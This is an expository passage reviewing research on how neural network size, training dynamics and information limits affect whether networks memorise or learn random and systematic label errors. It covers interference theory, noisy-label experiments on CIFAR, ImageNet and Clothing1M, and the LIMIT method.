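In the example so far, the small network could not represent the exception for snow. A model may also fail to learn a rare pattern that it could represent, because more common patterns compete for the same units. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this competition with mathematical proofs, small simulations and language models. Their rare tasks had correct answers, so the results are directly relevant to the version of the example with real dogs.

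Their simulations use up to 32 regression tasks, in which a model has to compute certain outputs from a list of random numbers. The tasks share one hidden layer of *N* units, and each has its own output layer. A task depends on several features of the input, some of which matter more than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best model of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, where

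utility of a feature = frequency of its task × importance of the feature to that task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another makes up 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with four units therefore uses all of them for the common task, even though the fourth feature hardly matters to that task. Only a model with at least five units learns anything about the rare task.

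Models trained on these mixtures behaved as the theorem predicts. The narrow ones failed on the rare tasks, and training them up to ten times longer did not reduce their error. Each task was learnable on its own, so the failure came from the mixture. Complexity, meaning the number of features a task needed, mattered as well as frequency. When tasks differed in both, models sometimes learned a feature of a rare task before the minor features of a more common one.

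The theorem describes the best small model, and a second part of the work explains how training arrives at it. Each batch of rare examples moves the weights a little towards the rare task, and the common examples that follow move them back, which is known as interference. Huang and colleagues calculate this effect for a single unit that two unrelated tasks share. Each step on the common task multiplies the unit's alignment with the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is now the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 13% of the alignment is left after 100 common steps.

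A wider model suffers less from this because it already does the common tasks well. Training adjusts weights in response to errors, so once the common tasks produce little error, they cause only small adjustments. The paper gives an upper bound on the size of the gradient, the adjustment that these tasks call for:

gradient from common tasks ≤ 2√(λδ),

where δ is the part of the common tasks that the model has not yet captured and λ is the highest utility among their features. As width grows, the smallest achievable δ shrinks, and what the model learned from the last rare examples is more likely to survive until the next ones.

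To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied the missing examples in a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned something from each batch but lost almost all of it before the next, while wide models retained enough to build on. Longer gaps made the rare task harder to learn at every width, but the effect was much larger in narrow models.

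The language-model experiment used five versions of OLMo, an openly available design, ranging from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text and inserted examples of two invented tasks. In one, 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to predict whether the first of two tokens came before the second in that order. In the other, it had to add the tokens' hidden values and keep the last two digits of the sum. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from roughly 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

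Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks. They also solved pairs of tokens that were not in the training data, so they had learned the rule and not just the examples. Interference also fell with size. For the ordering task, the researchers took the first-layer units most involved in it and compared the adjustments that ordinary text produced with those the task needed. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is zero when two sets of adjustments are unrelated. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch (±0.09), which the researchers attribute to random collisions between the two sets. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of ±0.02.

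None of these tasks contained wrong labels, so it is an inference that a rare error pattern would behave like a rare task. The inference is plausible because training treats the two alike. In a dataset the size of ImageNet, the 160 mislabelled coyotes would be about one image in 8,000, and ordinary coyotes would keep pushing the network back towards "coyote". But the inference is less certain because the simulated tasks used unrelated features and never contradicted each other, while an error pattern contradicts the correct labels of similar images. An error also may not need its own feature. A network that already detects snow, perhaps because snow helps it to recognise polar bears, could learn the annotators' mistake by changing a few weights in its output layer.

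The theory also predicts that small models will learn errors that are common and simple. The frequent swaps of trucks and automobiles in CIFAR-10, for example, would have a high utility at any width. If the inference holds, the errors that a small network avoids learning are mainly rare or complicated ones, and it also fails to learn the rare and complicated true patterns that Huang and colleagues actually measured.

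### Comparisons of patterned and random errors

Researchers can test the local-majority condition without varying the size of the network. If the condition holds, errors that move a class's examples to a single wrong class should do little extra damage while they are in the minority, but a great deal once they are as common as the correct label. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a random other class for each wrong label in one set of runs and always the next class in the list in the other. They lengthened training as they added errors, so that the network saw the same number of correct labels each time. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

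| Share of wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random class | CIFAR-10, next class | CIFAR-100, random class | CIFAR-100, next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

The results fit the prediction well. When up to a third of the labels were wrong, patterned errors did about as much damage as random ones, and on CIFAR-100 they did less damage at 23%. With 50% patterned errors, the correct class and the next class were equally common, and accuracy collapsed. With random errors at the same rate, the correct label was still nine times as common as any single wrong one on CIFAR-10. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the scores in the top row differ by up to 3.4 points without any errors. Peng and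 Jin used only one network for these runs, so the table cannot show whether a smaller one would have stayed accurate at higher error rates.

The condition may also explain why human errors lowered accuracy more than artificial ones in Wei and colleagues' comparison. The artificial errors were spread evenly across the images in each class, while the human errors were concentrated on confusing images, where they are more likely to be in the majority. Accuracy was about 4 points lower with human errors than with artificial ones even when the labels came from a majority vote and only 9% of them were wrong. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, possibly because wrong labels prevailed across some whole classes. The artificial errors had the same flip probabilities, so they would have reproduced that pattern.

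Wei and colleagues also checked ResNet-34's predictions on its own training images. They counted an image as memorised if the network gave any class a probability above 95%. The network made more of these confident predictions on mislabelled images while training on human labels than while training on labels with artificial errors. The researchers suggest that people make mistakes on misleading images, whose wrong labels are easier to fit. Their count cannot separate memorisation in the narrower sense from learned error, because a network that has learned the annotators' rule will also be confident about images that fit that rule. They did not repeat this analysis with larger or smaller networks.

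Patterned errors can lower accuracy well before they reach a majority, at least when data are scarce. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters that chooses among fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. A language model had written the 2,818 training messages and their labels. They replaced a fifth of the labels with either a random option or a plausible error, meaning the wrong option that earlier copies of the classifier had ranked highest. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5% with random errors and to 79.4% with plausible ones.

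Four-fifths of the labels for each option were still correct, so a classifier that had fitted the label frequencies perfectly should have got every clear-cut message right. But there were only about 78 messages for each option, so some groups of similar messages could have had mostly wrong labels by chance. The plausible errors could also go in one direction only. If messages about logins are labelled "password" but messages about passwords are labelled something else, the classifier will tend to choose "password" for ambiguous messages, as in the example of the blurred photographs. Each of these results comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also point out that they did not test errors that always go to one implausible option, so they cannot say whether the plausibility or the consistency of the errors caused the damage.

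The replaced labels were artificial, so the study provides only limited evidence about the mistakes that language models make themselves. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the labels on the test messages. On questions with named options, it disagreed with 33 labels, and in 16 of those cases it chose the same wrong option that the researchers had used for their plausible errors. Real errors may therefore fall between the two artificial kinds. The researchers estimate that errors at this rate would reduce accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

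Khan and Misri trained Laya in only one size, but they compared it with a much simpler classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences. The simpler classifier lost more accuracy than Laya, 10.1 points against 7.4 with plausible errors and 6.9 against 3.4 with random ones. It should have lost less if simplicity protected a model from patterned errors. When the plausible errors rose to 40%, the simpler classifier's accuracy fell by 35 points, although correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones. The comparison is weak evidence about size, because Laya had already been trained on other text and the two classifiers work in entirely different ways.

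Errors in images from the web had the opposite effect to human errors. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, searched the web for the class names in Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), and paid workers to check the results. They then replaced up to 80% of the training images with images that the search had wrongly returned for the same class. For comparison, they trained networks on the original images with random wrong labels.

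The web errors usually did less harm than the random ones. Trained from scratch, the network Inception-ResNet-v2 reached an average accuracy of 64.9% on Mini-ImageNet with web errors and 58.3% with random ones. On Stanford Cars it reached 77.7% and 53.8%. Each figure is the best accuracy at any point in training, averaged over ten error rates. As training continued, accuracy fell far below its peak with random errors. It fell much less with web errors, and on Stanford Cars hardly at all, which led Jiang and colleagues to doubt that networks always learn general patterns before they fit the errors.

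They suggest that web errors are less harmful because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Another reason is probably that many of the wrong images show things outside the dataset's classes. For example, a search for ladybirds returned flies and other insects. A network trained on these images may learn to call flies ladybirds, but this mistake does not lower its score because no test image shows a fly. In the coyote example, the mislabelled animals also appear in the test, so the learned error lowers the network's score.

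This is the only one of the four comparisons that included image networks of different sizes. Jiang and colleagues took seven networks already trained on ImageNet, with between 2.2 and 54.2 million parameters, and trained them further on the flawed datasets. Networks that had done better on ImageNet also tended to do better after training on web errors, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. The smallest network, MobileNet-V2, was also the weakest on ImageNet, so these results are no evidence that small networks have an advantage.

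They do not show that size itself helps, either. The seven networks differ in design as well as size, and the most accurate on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B5, has about half as many parameters as the largest. The networks had also seen correct labels for the Mini-ImageNet classes during earlier training on ImageNet. When the researchers trained the same designs from scratch, they found no such correlation. To test the coyote example directly, researchers could train a single design at several widths on data where wrong labels outnumber correct ones in one recognisable group, such as animals in snow. They could then check its answers on new images from that group.

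## How many wrong labels a network can store, and what limiting that information prevents

Random errors, unlike the snow rule, take up more of a network's storage as their number grows, so a small enough network cannot store them all. Northcutt and colleagues cited *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, by Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), as a precedent for their idea that networks with less capacity copy fewer of the annotators' mistakes. The paper proves that a network whose weights hold little information about random errors cannot fit them. But the proof does not rule out fitting errors that follow a rule, and the experiments do not vary network size.

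### Label-noise information

The entropy of a random quantity measures how uncertain it is, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label drawn at random from ten classes has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(*y* | *x*) is the uncertainty that remains about the given labels *y* for someone who has the images *x* and knows how the annotators behave. If every image has one definite true class and annotators never err, it is zero. If a label is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are spread evenly over the other *k* − 1 classes, each label has a conditional entropy of

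h(*p*) + *p* log₂(*k* − 1), where h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the label is wrong, and the second is the uncertainty about which wrong label it is.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The weights *w* of a trained network depend on the labels it saw, so they can reveal something about those labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this the label-noise information:

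I(*w*; *y* | *x*) = H(*y* | *x*) − H(*y* | *x*, *w*).

The label-noise information is zero if the weights don't help to guess which labels the annotators got wrong. If the network has interpolated its training set, anyone with the images and the weights can recover every label, so the label-noise information equals H(*y* | *x*).

### Why ordinary training stores wrong labels

The quantity comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, who found it inside the usual training objective. For a fixed labelling process, the expected cross-entropy on the training set is

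H(*y* | *x*) − I(*w*; *y* | *x*) + *D*,

where *D* is the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the best ones that anybody could work out from the images and the weights. The data fix the first term. Training can therefore lower the total by reducing *D*, which cannot go below zero, or by storing more label noise.

One remedy is to add a penalty of β times the label-noise information. With β = 1 the two information terms cancel, leaving H(*y* | *x*) + *D*. A perfect memoriser then scores as well as a network that has learned only the true label frequencies, so β must exceed 1 to prevent memorisation. Harutyunyan and colleagues miss this because they write *D* as the distance from the true label frequencies, which cannot be right for a network that has memorised its labels and has a cross-entropy of zero. Achille and Soatto have the correct term and derive the threshold. They tested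 this threshold with an approximate penalty on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and very different network designs all switched from fitting the labels to ignoring them at similar values of β, close to 1.

A network that learns from noisy labels must store some information about them in its weights. But Achille and Soatto point out that the information needed to learn the underlying pattern stays below a fixed amount as the dataset grows, while the information needed to memorise noise grows in proportion to the number of examples.

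### A lower limit on training errors

The main theorem connects the stored information with *r*, the expected share of training images on which the network's prediction differs from the given label. For *n* images it implies

h(*r*) + *r* log₂(*k* − 1) ≥ [H(*y* | *x*) − I(*w*; *y* | *x*)] / *n*.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. Someone who knows the network's prediction and wants the given label must learn whether the two match, which takes h(*r*) bits on average. If they don't match, the person must also learn which of the other *k* − 1 labels was given, which takes at most log₂(*k* − 1) bits. The left side is therefore the most uncertainty about the given label that the prediction can leave. The right side is the uncertainty left by the images and weights. The prediction is computed from the images and weights, so it cannot leave less uncertainty than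 they do. If the weights hold little information about the label noise, *r* must be large.

Harutyunyan and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which they change 80% of the labels to random wrong digits. Each label then has a conditional entropy of 0.72 + 0.8 × 3.17 = 3.26 bits. The table shows the lowest training error that the inequality allows. The first two rows are their figures, and the rest use the same formula.

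| Label noise stored per image | Lowest possible training error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 80% |
| 1 bit | 40.5% |
| 2 bits | 18% |
| 3 bits | 2.6% |
| 3.26 bits | 0% |

In one demonstration, only 20% of the training labels were correct, so a network that recognised every digit would have a training accuracy of 20%, the ideal result. Under standard training, a network with four hidden layers of 512 units soon exceeded 20%, even with dropout or a penalty on large weights. With the researchers' own method, it stayed at 20% and did well on correctly labelled digits. The theorem alone does not guarantee that it will recognise digits well, because a network that answers "seven" every time also stores no label noise.

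They also use a theorem by Xu and Raginsky to argue that stored label noise harms accuracy on new data. The theorem limits the expected gap between training and test error to at most √(2σ²I/*n*), where *I* is all the information that the weights hold about the training set, measured in nats, and σ is ½ for error rates. If a network stores one bit of noise per label, this limit is at least 59 percentage points, however much data is collected. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing about the network's accuracy on new data, but that is not evidence that the network is inaccurate.

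### Errors that need no storage

How much a limit on label-noise information can prevent depends on how unpredictable the errors are. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Harutyunyan and colleagues used uniform noise and "pair noise", which relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. At a noise rate of 40%, the label of a truck, bird, deer or cat has an entropy of h(0.4) = 0.97 bits, and labels in the other six classes have none.

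| Errors in a ten-class dataset | Share of labels wrong | Entropy per label | Entropy per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, 40% | 40% | 2.24 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Pair noise, 40% of four classes | 16% | 0.39 bits | 2.4 bits |
| One class always given another's label | 10% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the bottom row, the image completely determines the label, even though the label is wrong. There is no label noise to store, so the label-noise information is zero whatever the network does, and the theorem allows zero training error. A network that fits these labels has learned an error without memorising anything.

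The coyotes in snow are an intermediate case. The small network's cross-entropy of 0.55 nats and the larger one's 0.36 nats correspond to 0.80 and 0.52 bits per photograph. The larger network saves 0.28 bits by learning the snow rule, and only the remaining 0.52 bits count as label-noise information. A method that kept the label-noise information close to zero would stop the network from memorising the exceptions to the rule, but the network would still classify coyotes in snow as dogs.

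### How LIMIT works

Computing the label-noise information exactly is impractical because it depends on every set of labels the annotators might have produced. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead restrict how labels reach the weights. In standard training, a label enters only through the gradient at the network's outputs, which is the predicted probabilities minus the given label, written as 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. Training then computes the adjustments to all earlier layers from this gradient, without using the label again.

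Their method, LIMIT, replaces this gradient with a prediction made by a second network that takes only the image as input. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. The classifier computes its class probabilities.
2. The second network computes its own class probabilities for the same images.
3. The difference between the two sets of probabilities becomes the predicted gradient, which is used to adjust the classifier.
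4. The given labels supply the ordinary gradient, and the second network is adjusted so that its prediction comes closer to it. A penalty keeps the predicted gradients small.

The classifier learns from the second network's guesses, and only the second network learns from the labels. If one frog is labelled "truck" by accident, the second network will probably still guess "frog", because it has been trained on many correctly labelled frogs, and the error won't reach the classifier. But if annotators label most frogs in one kind of photograph "truck", the second network can learn that mistake and pass it on to the classifier.

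The second network could also memorise the random errors and pass them on. The strict guarantee assumes that its weights do not depend on the labels, but step 4 makes them depend on the labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove another limit on the information in each gradient, but this limit is finite only if random noise is added to the predictions. Their main version adds none because it worked well and trained faster without it. In practice, LIMIT therefore relies on the penalty in step 4, which they found essential for preventing memorisation. They mention using a small second network as an alternative, which would have tested the effect of size, but the one they used had the same design as the classifier.

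### Gains on random and systematic errors

The table compares LIMIT with standard training and with DMI, a method designed to handle class-dependent noise. With a warm start, the second network begins as a copy of a classifier trained in the standard way. DMI also starts from such a classifier. All scores are accuracies on correctly labelled test images.

| Training labels | Standard | DMI | LIMIT | LIMIT, warm start |
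|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 20% | 85.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 40% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 80% | 38.8% | 38.9% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 20% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 81.8% | 89.6% | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform 40% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 58.4% | 59.2% |
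| Clothing1M | 68.9% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 71.4% |

At a noise rate of 40% on CIFAR-10, LIMIT with a warm start raises accuracy by 9.3 points with uniform noise and 6.5 with pair noise. However, pair noise at this rate makes only 16% of the labels wrong, so uniform noise at 20% is a closer match. Pair noise lowers accuracy more per wrong label. LIMIT recovers 60% of the accuracy that standard training loses to pair noise, compared with nearly all of the loss from uniform noise at 20%. A second version of LIMIT, which fits the gradients by absolute instead of squared error, recovers 75% of the loss from pair noise.

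LIMIT still helps a good deal with pair noise, and restores accuracy completely at 20% noise. This is expected, because the local-majority condition holds in all of these CIFAR-10 experiments, so the harm comes from memorising individual errors. Limiting memorisation should not help where a wrong label is the most common one.

Clothing1M, a collection of a million pictures in 14 clothing categories, is the only realistic test. About 40% of its labels are wrong, and the errors depend on the picture. LIMIT scores 2.5 points higher than standard training, a much smaller gain than on CIFAR-10 with the same share of uniform errors. The kind of error could explain the difference, but the images and the network also differ, and the CIFAR results come from single runs. On Clothing1M, LIMIT and DMI are effectively tied, because each score has a sampling error of almost half a point.

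The second network can also help find wrong labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues ranked training images by the distance between the predicted gradient and the ordinary one, which is large when the given label is unexpected. With uniform noise, a randomly chosen wrong label ranked above a randomly chosen correct one more than 99% of the time. With 40% pair noise on CIFAR-10, the figure fell to 91%, because the distance is smaller for errors that follow a pattern the network has partly learned.

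A more recent method gives similar results on a larger dataset. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how well an extra output can predict random labels, and adds a penalty that makes it predict them less well. When 10% of ImageNet's training labels were randomised, a network trained with the penalty fit those labels less closely but still fit the intact ones well. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strong enough to have this effect.

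### What these experiments imply about size

Harutyunyan and colleagues used a ResNet-34 for both CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for Clothing1M. On MNIST they used a fully connected network for the demonstration and a small convolutional one for the main comparison. They never trained the same design at two sizes, so their results show that changing the training method reduces memorisation at a fixed size. This is closer to the view that training matters most than to the claim Northcutt and colleagues cited them for.

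Width, depth and the number of weights do not appear in the theorem either. Size only limits how much information the weights can hold, and the amount they actually hold depends on training. Achille and Soatto compared the effects of size and information on CIFAR-10 with its ordinary labels. As they added weights to a network, its test error levelled off instead of rising. When they kept the design fixed and varied the penalty on information, test error followed the classical curve, high at both extremes. In his doctoral thesis, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (2023), Harutyunyan calls it well established that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity.

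In *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) conclude from a theoretical analysis that a model with lower capacity may do better on noisy labels. But they consider it hard to find the best capacity for a given task, so their method restricts what a network can learn without making it smaller.

### Whether real networks run out of room

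Small size protects a network from random errors only if the errors would take up a large part of its storage. Researchers estimate that storage by training networks on random data, which can only be memorised. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings of tokens and increased the number of strings until the stored information stopped growing. The models held about 3.6 bits per weight, which varied little with width or depth. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. An earlier estimate for language models was about 2 bits per weight.

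Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method on a task closer to image labelling. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on pairs of numbers with random labels and found that the networks stored about 0.785 bits per weight. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet result gives a rough check for image networks. Their Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, so by the inequality above it stored at least 9.2 of the almost 10 bits in each label, or about 12 million bits in total. The network has roughly 24 million weights, so it stored at least half a bit per weight.

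The table gives estimates of how many weights it takes to store different sets of wrong labels, based on the highest and lowest measured rates. The ImageNet row assumes that 12% of the training labels are wrong, the share that Volkov and colleagues found in the validation set, and that the errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

| Labels to store | Label noise | Weights needed at 3.6 bits each | Weights needed at 0.785 bits each |
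|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% (40,000 images) | 16,000 bits | 4,300 | 20,000 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform 40% (40,000 images) | 90,000 bits | 25,000 | 114,000 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels random (50,000 images) | 166,000 bits | 46,000 | 212,000 |
| ImageNet, 12% wrong (1.3 million images) | 2.2 million bits | 0.6 million | 2.8 million |

ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so storing the wrong labels from 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10 would use at most about half a percent of its storage capacity. Lack of capacity therefore cannot limit memorisation in such experiments, and a network would have to be a hundred times smaller for capacity to matter much.

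The answer is less clear for ImageNet. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, and at the lower rate the wrong labels would fill nearly a quarter of its storage, compared with about 3% for NASNet-large. The network must also store everything else it learns. However, real errors are partly predictable and so take less space than these figures suggest, and at the higher rate they would fill only about 5% of ResNet-18's storage. Storage might therefore affect how many of the wrong training labels ResNet-18 memorises, but it would not directly explain the reversal that Northcutt and colleagues found, which concerned learned errors on images outside the training set.

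Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks of eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The width needed to fit all the labels grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images. Most of the weights in these networks connect one layer to the next, so the number of weights grows with the square of the width, or about the 0.8th power of the number of images. Doubling the dataset therefore takes about 1.7 times as many weights, slightly fewer than the doubling expected if each weight stored a fixed number of bits. The width needed to fit correct labels also grew with the dataset, with powers of 0.2 to 0.4, so a network too narrow to fit all the wrong labels may also fail to fit some of the correct ones.

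### Memorisation can be too slow before storage is full

Attri and Guth stopped each run after 100 epochs, so some of their narrow networks may have had enough room but not enough time. Song and Ye measured how strongly the two are connected. In their transformers, the number of epochs needed to memorise random labels depended almost entirely on *f*, the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill:

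epochs ≈ 12 × e^(11.1*f*).

By this formula, memorising the labels takes about 21 epochs when they fill 5% of the network's capacity, 190 at 25% and 3,100 at 50%. A network trained for 100 epochs could fill only about a fifth of its capacity. The formula was fitted to small transformers and may not apply to image networks. If it does even roughly, ResNet-18 could leave many of ImageNet's random errors unlearned even though it had the capacity to store them.

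Song and Ye's formula may be compatible with Attri and Guth's finding that each image needs fewer presentations when the dataset is larger. By Attri and Guth's fitted curve, a network four times their base width took about 59 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 random labels and 36 epochs on 50,000. With correct labels, 50,000 images took about 12 epochs. If its filters are the usual size, that network has roughly 10 million weights, so even 50,000 random labels would fill only about 2% of its capacity by Song and Ye's estimate. At that share, their formula predicts almost no slowing, and some other effect can dominate. Attri and Guth ran each combination only once.

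Researchers also disagree about whether a network has to run out of capacity before it learns general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, performance on new text began to improve once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model which cannot store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so finds what they have in common. Of these studies, this one best supports the idea that a lack of capacity itself forces a network to learn general patterns.

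Song and Ye found that small models can learn a rule without memorising the training set first, even when they have more than enough capacity to memorise it. They trained transformers on half of all the possible problems in modular division, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed prime, and tested them on the other half. Small models solved the unseen problems as soon as they had fitted the training ones, while larger models memorised the answers first and found the rule later. The switch happened at roughly the size where models began to memorise random labels faster than they learned to divide, although this predicted size was typically about 50% too high. In these models, small size helped by making memorisation slow relative to learning the rule. All the training answers were correct, however, so the experiment does not show what a small model would do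 with wrong ones.

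## The view that training order and regularisation matter more than size

Small size helped Song and Ye's transformers by slowing memorisation more than it slowed learning. If small size generally helps in this way, anything else with the same effect should protect a network of any size. The main evidence for this view comes from Arpit and colleagues, who studied the order in which networks learn and the effect of constraints such as dropout. They also compared networks of different sizes and found no advantage for small ones.

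Most of the experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits or a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They added noise either by giving images random labels or by replacing the images with random pixels.

### Noisy digits needed a larger network

On ordinary MNIST, a network with 4,096 units per layer came close to the best possible accuracy on validation images, which are held out from training. When the training set contained noise, only a larger network reached the best validation accuracy. The same was true on CIFAR-10 when the noise consisted of random images. With random labels on CIFAR-10, Arpit and colleagues saw no relation between capacity and validation accuracy.

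This contradicts the classical advice to restrict capacity so that a network can learn only the most regular patterns. Arpit and colleagues note that these networks can fit the whole training set anyway. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from the real examples, while a smaller one has to fit both with the same units. They add that a smaller network would be enough for the best accuracy if the training data had no noise.

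They offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it. If it is right, the smaller networks' trouble would have to come from interference between noise and real examples during training, not simply from a lack of storage. A network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units has about 20 million weights. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, the lower of the two rates measured since, random labels for 50,000 digits would fill only about 1% of its storage. Huang and colleagues later found that interference between tasks falls as networks grow, although all their tasks had correct answers.

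Northcutt and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that small size protects against label noise, which is odd because in its direct comparisons extra capacity either improved accuracy on noisy data or made no visible difference. The noise was also random throughout, so the experiments are weak evidence about annotators' systematic errors.

Another result fits Northcutt and colleagues' reading better. Arpit and colleagues counted the epochs a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy, varying first the network's width and then the number of examples. Narrower networks and larger datasets both lengthened training, and the effect was stronger when more of the images were random pixels. For real images, adding units soon stopped shortening training by much. A small network would therefore leave more of the noise unlearned than a large one after the same number of epochs, but longer training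 would remove this protection.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over to wrong labels, because the noise in this experiment was in the images. Attri and Guth found the opposite effect with random labels on real images, where larger datasets took fewer epochs to memorise.

### Signs that networks learn patterns before noise

If a network stored each training example separately, all the examples should be about equally hard to learn. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch, repeated this 100 times with new starting weights and a new order of examples, and recorded how often the network got each of 1,000 examples wrong. For random images, the error rates varied across examples about as much as chance would produce (a standard deviation of at most five percentage points over 100 runs). For real data they varied far more. The network got many examples right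 almost every time and others wrong almost every time, presumably because the easy ones fit patterns that it reliably learns within an epoch. Error rates for real images with random labels varied less than for real data but more than chance would produce, so the network was still using some shared patterns.

A second test measured how strongly each training example affected the network's later loss. Only a few examples had a large effect when the data were real, but almost all did when the data were random, as one would expect if the network had to store each one. The test used a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, and 1,000 shrunken images of digits.

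Arpit and colleagues also tracked how complicated the learned function became during training. They call an image *x* critical if a tiny change to it alters the network's answer. Formally, there must be another image *x̂* such that

class predicted for *x̂* ≠ class predicted for *x*, and no pixel differs by more than *r*.

An image *x* is critical if the network assigns a different class to some altered version *x̂* in which no pixel has changed by more than *r*. The researchers set *r* to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, far too small a change for a person to notice. The *critical sample ratio* is the share of images in a set that are critical. A high ratio means that the boundaries between predicted classes pass close to many images, which is likely if the network has made many individual exceptions. To find *x̂*, the researchers moved each image step by step in the direction that should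 change the network's output, with some randomness to keep the search from getting stuck. The search can miss critical images, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio.

The critical sample ratio rose during training and then levelled off, ending higher for noisier data. In runs where between 20% and 80% of the labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set. It then fell as the network fitted the noise, and the ratio climbed steeply. The network evidently learned a fairly simple function that worked on new images before it learned a more complicated one that fitted the random labels. The peak was lower with more noise, so random labels did some harm even before the network had memorised them.

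### Why patterns come first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two stages occur in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Their data form two clouds of points in *p* dimensions, one centred on a vector **v** and the other on −**v**. A coin toss replaces a share Δ of the labels, so about Δ/2 of them are wrong. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

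(1/*n*) × sum over all examples of (given label − predicted probability) × example.

The difference between an example's label and the classifier's prediction determines how strongly that example pulls on the weights. Suppose 20 of 100 examples have wrong labels. At first the classifier gives each class a probability of about 50%, so every example pulls with a strength of about 0.5. The 80 correct examples pull towards the true rule with a total strength of about 40, and the 20 wrong ones pull against it with about 10. The classifier therefore learns the true rule and starts to give the mislabelled examples their true labels.

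This progress weakens the pull of the correct examples. Once the classifier gives the true class a probability of 80%, each correct example pulls with a strength of 0.2 and each mislabelled one with 0.8. The totals are now 16 on each side, so they cancel and the rule stops improving. But each point also has its own random displacement from the centre of its cloud. With many dimensions, these displacements point in nearly unrelated directions, so the pulls along them hardly cancel. Each mislabelled example now pulls four times as hard as each correct one, and the classifier begins to fit the mislabelled examples one at a time.

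Under the theorem, if the clouds are compact enough and *p*/*n* lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1, both stages occur with probability approaching 1 as *n* and *p* grow. In the first stage, accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises from about 50% to almost 100%. In the second, the classifier memorises every wrong label. Size does play a part, since the number of dimensions is also the number of weights that matter. With 20% wrong labels, the theorem guarantees memorisation only if there are more than 0.8 dimensions per example.

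In a deep network, too, each example's influence on the weights scales with the difference between its label and the network's prediction. When Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, the network also first predicted the true labels of many mislabelled images and later switched to the wrong ones.

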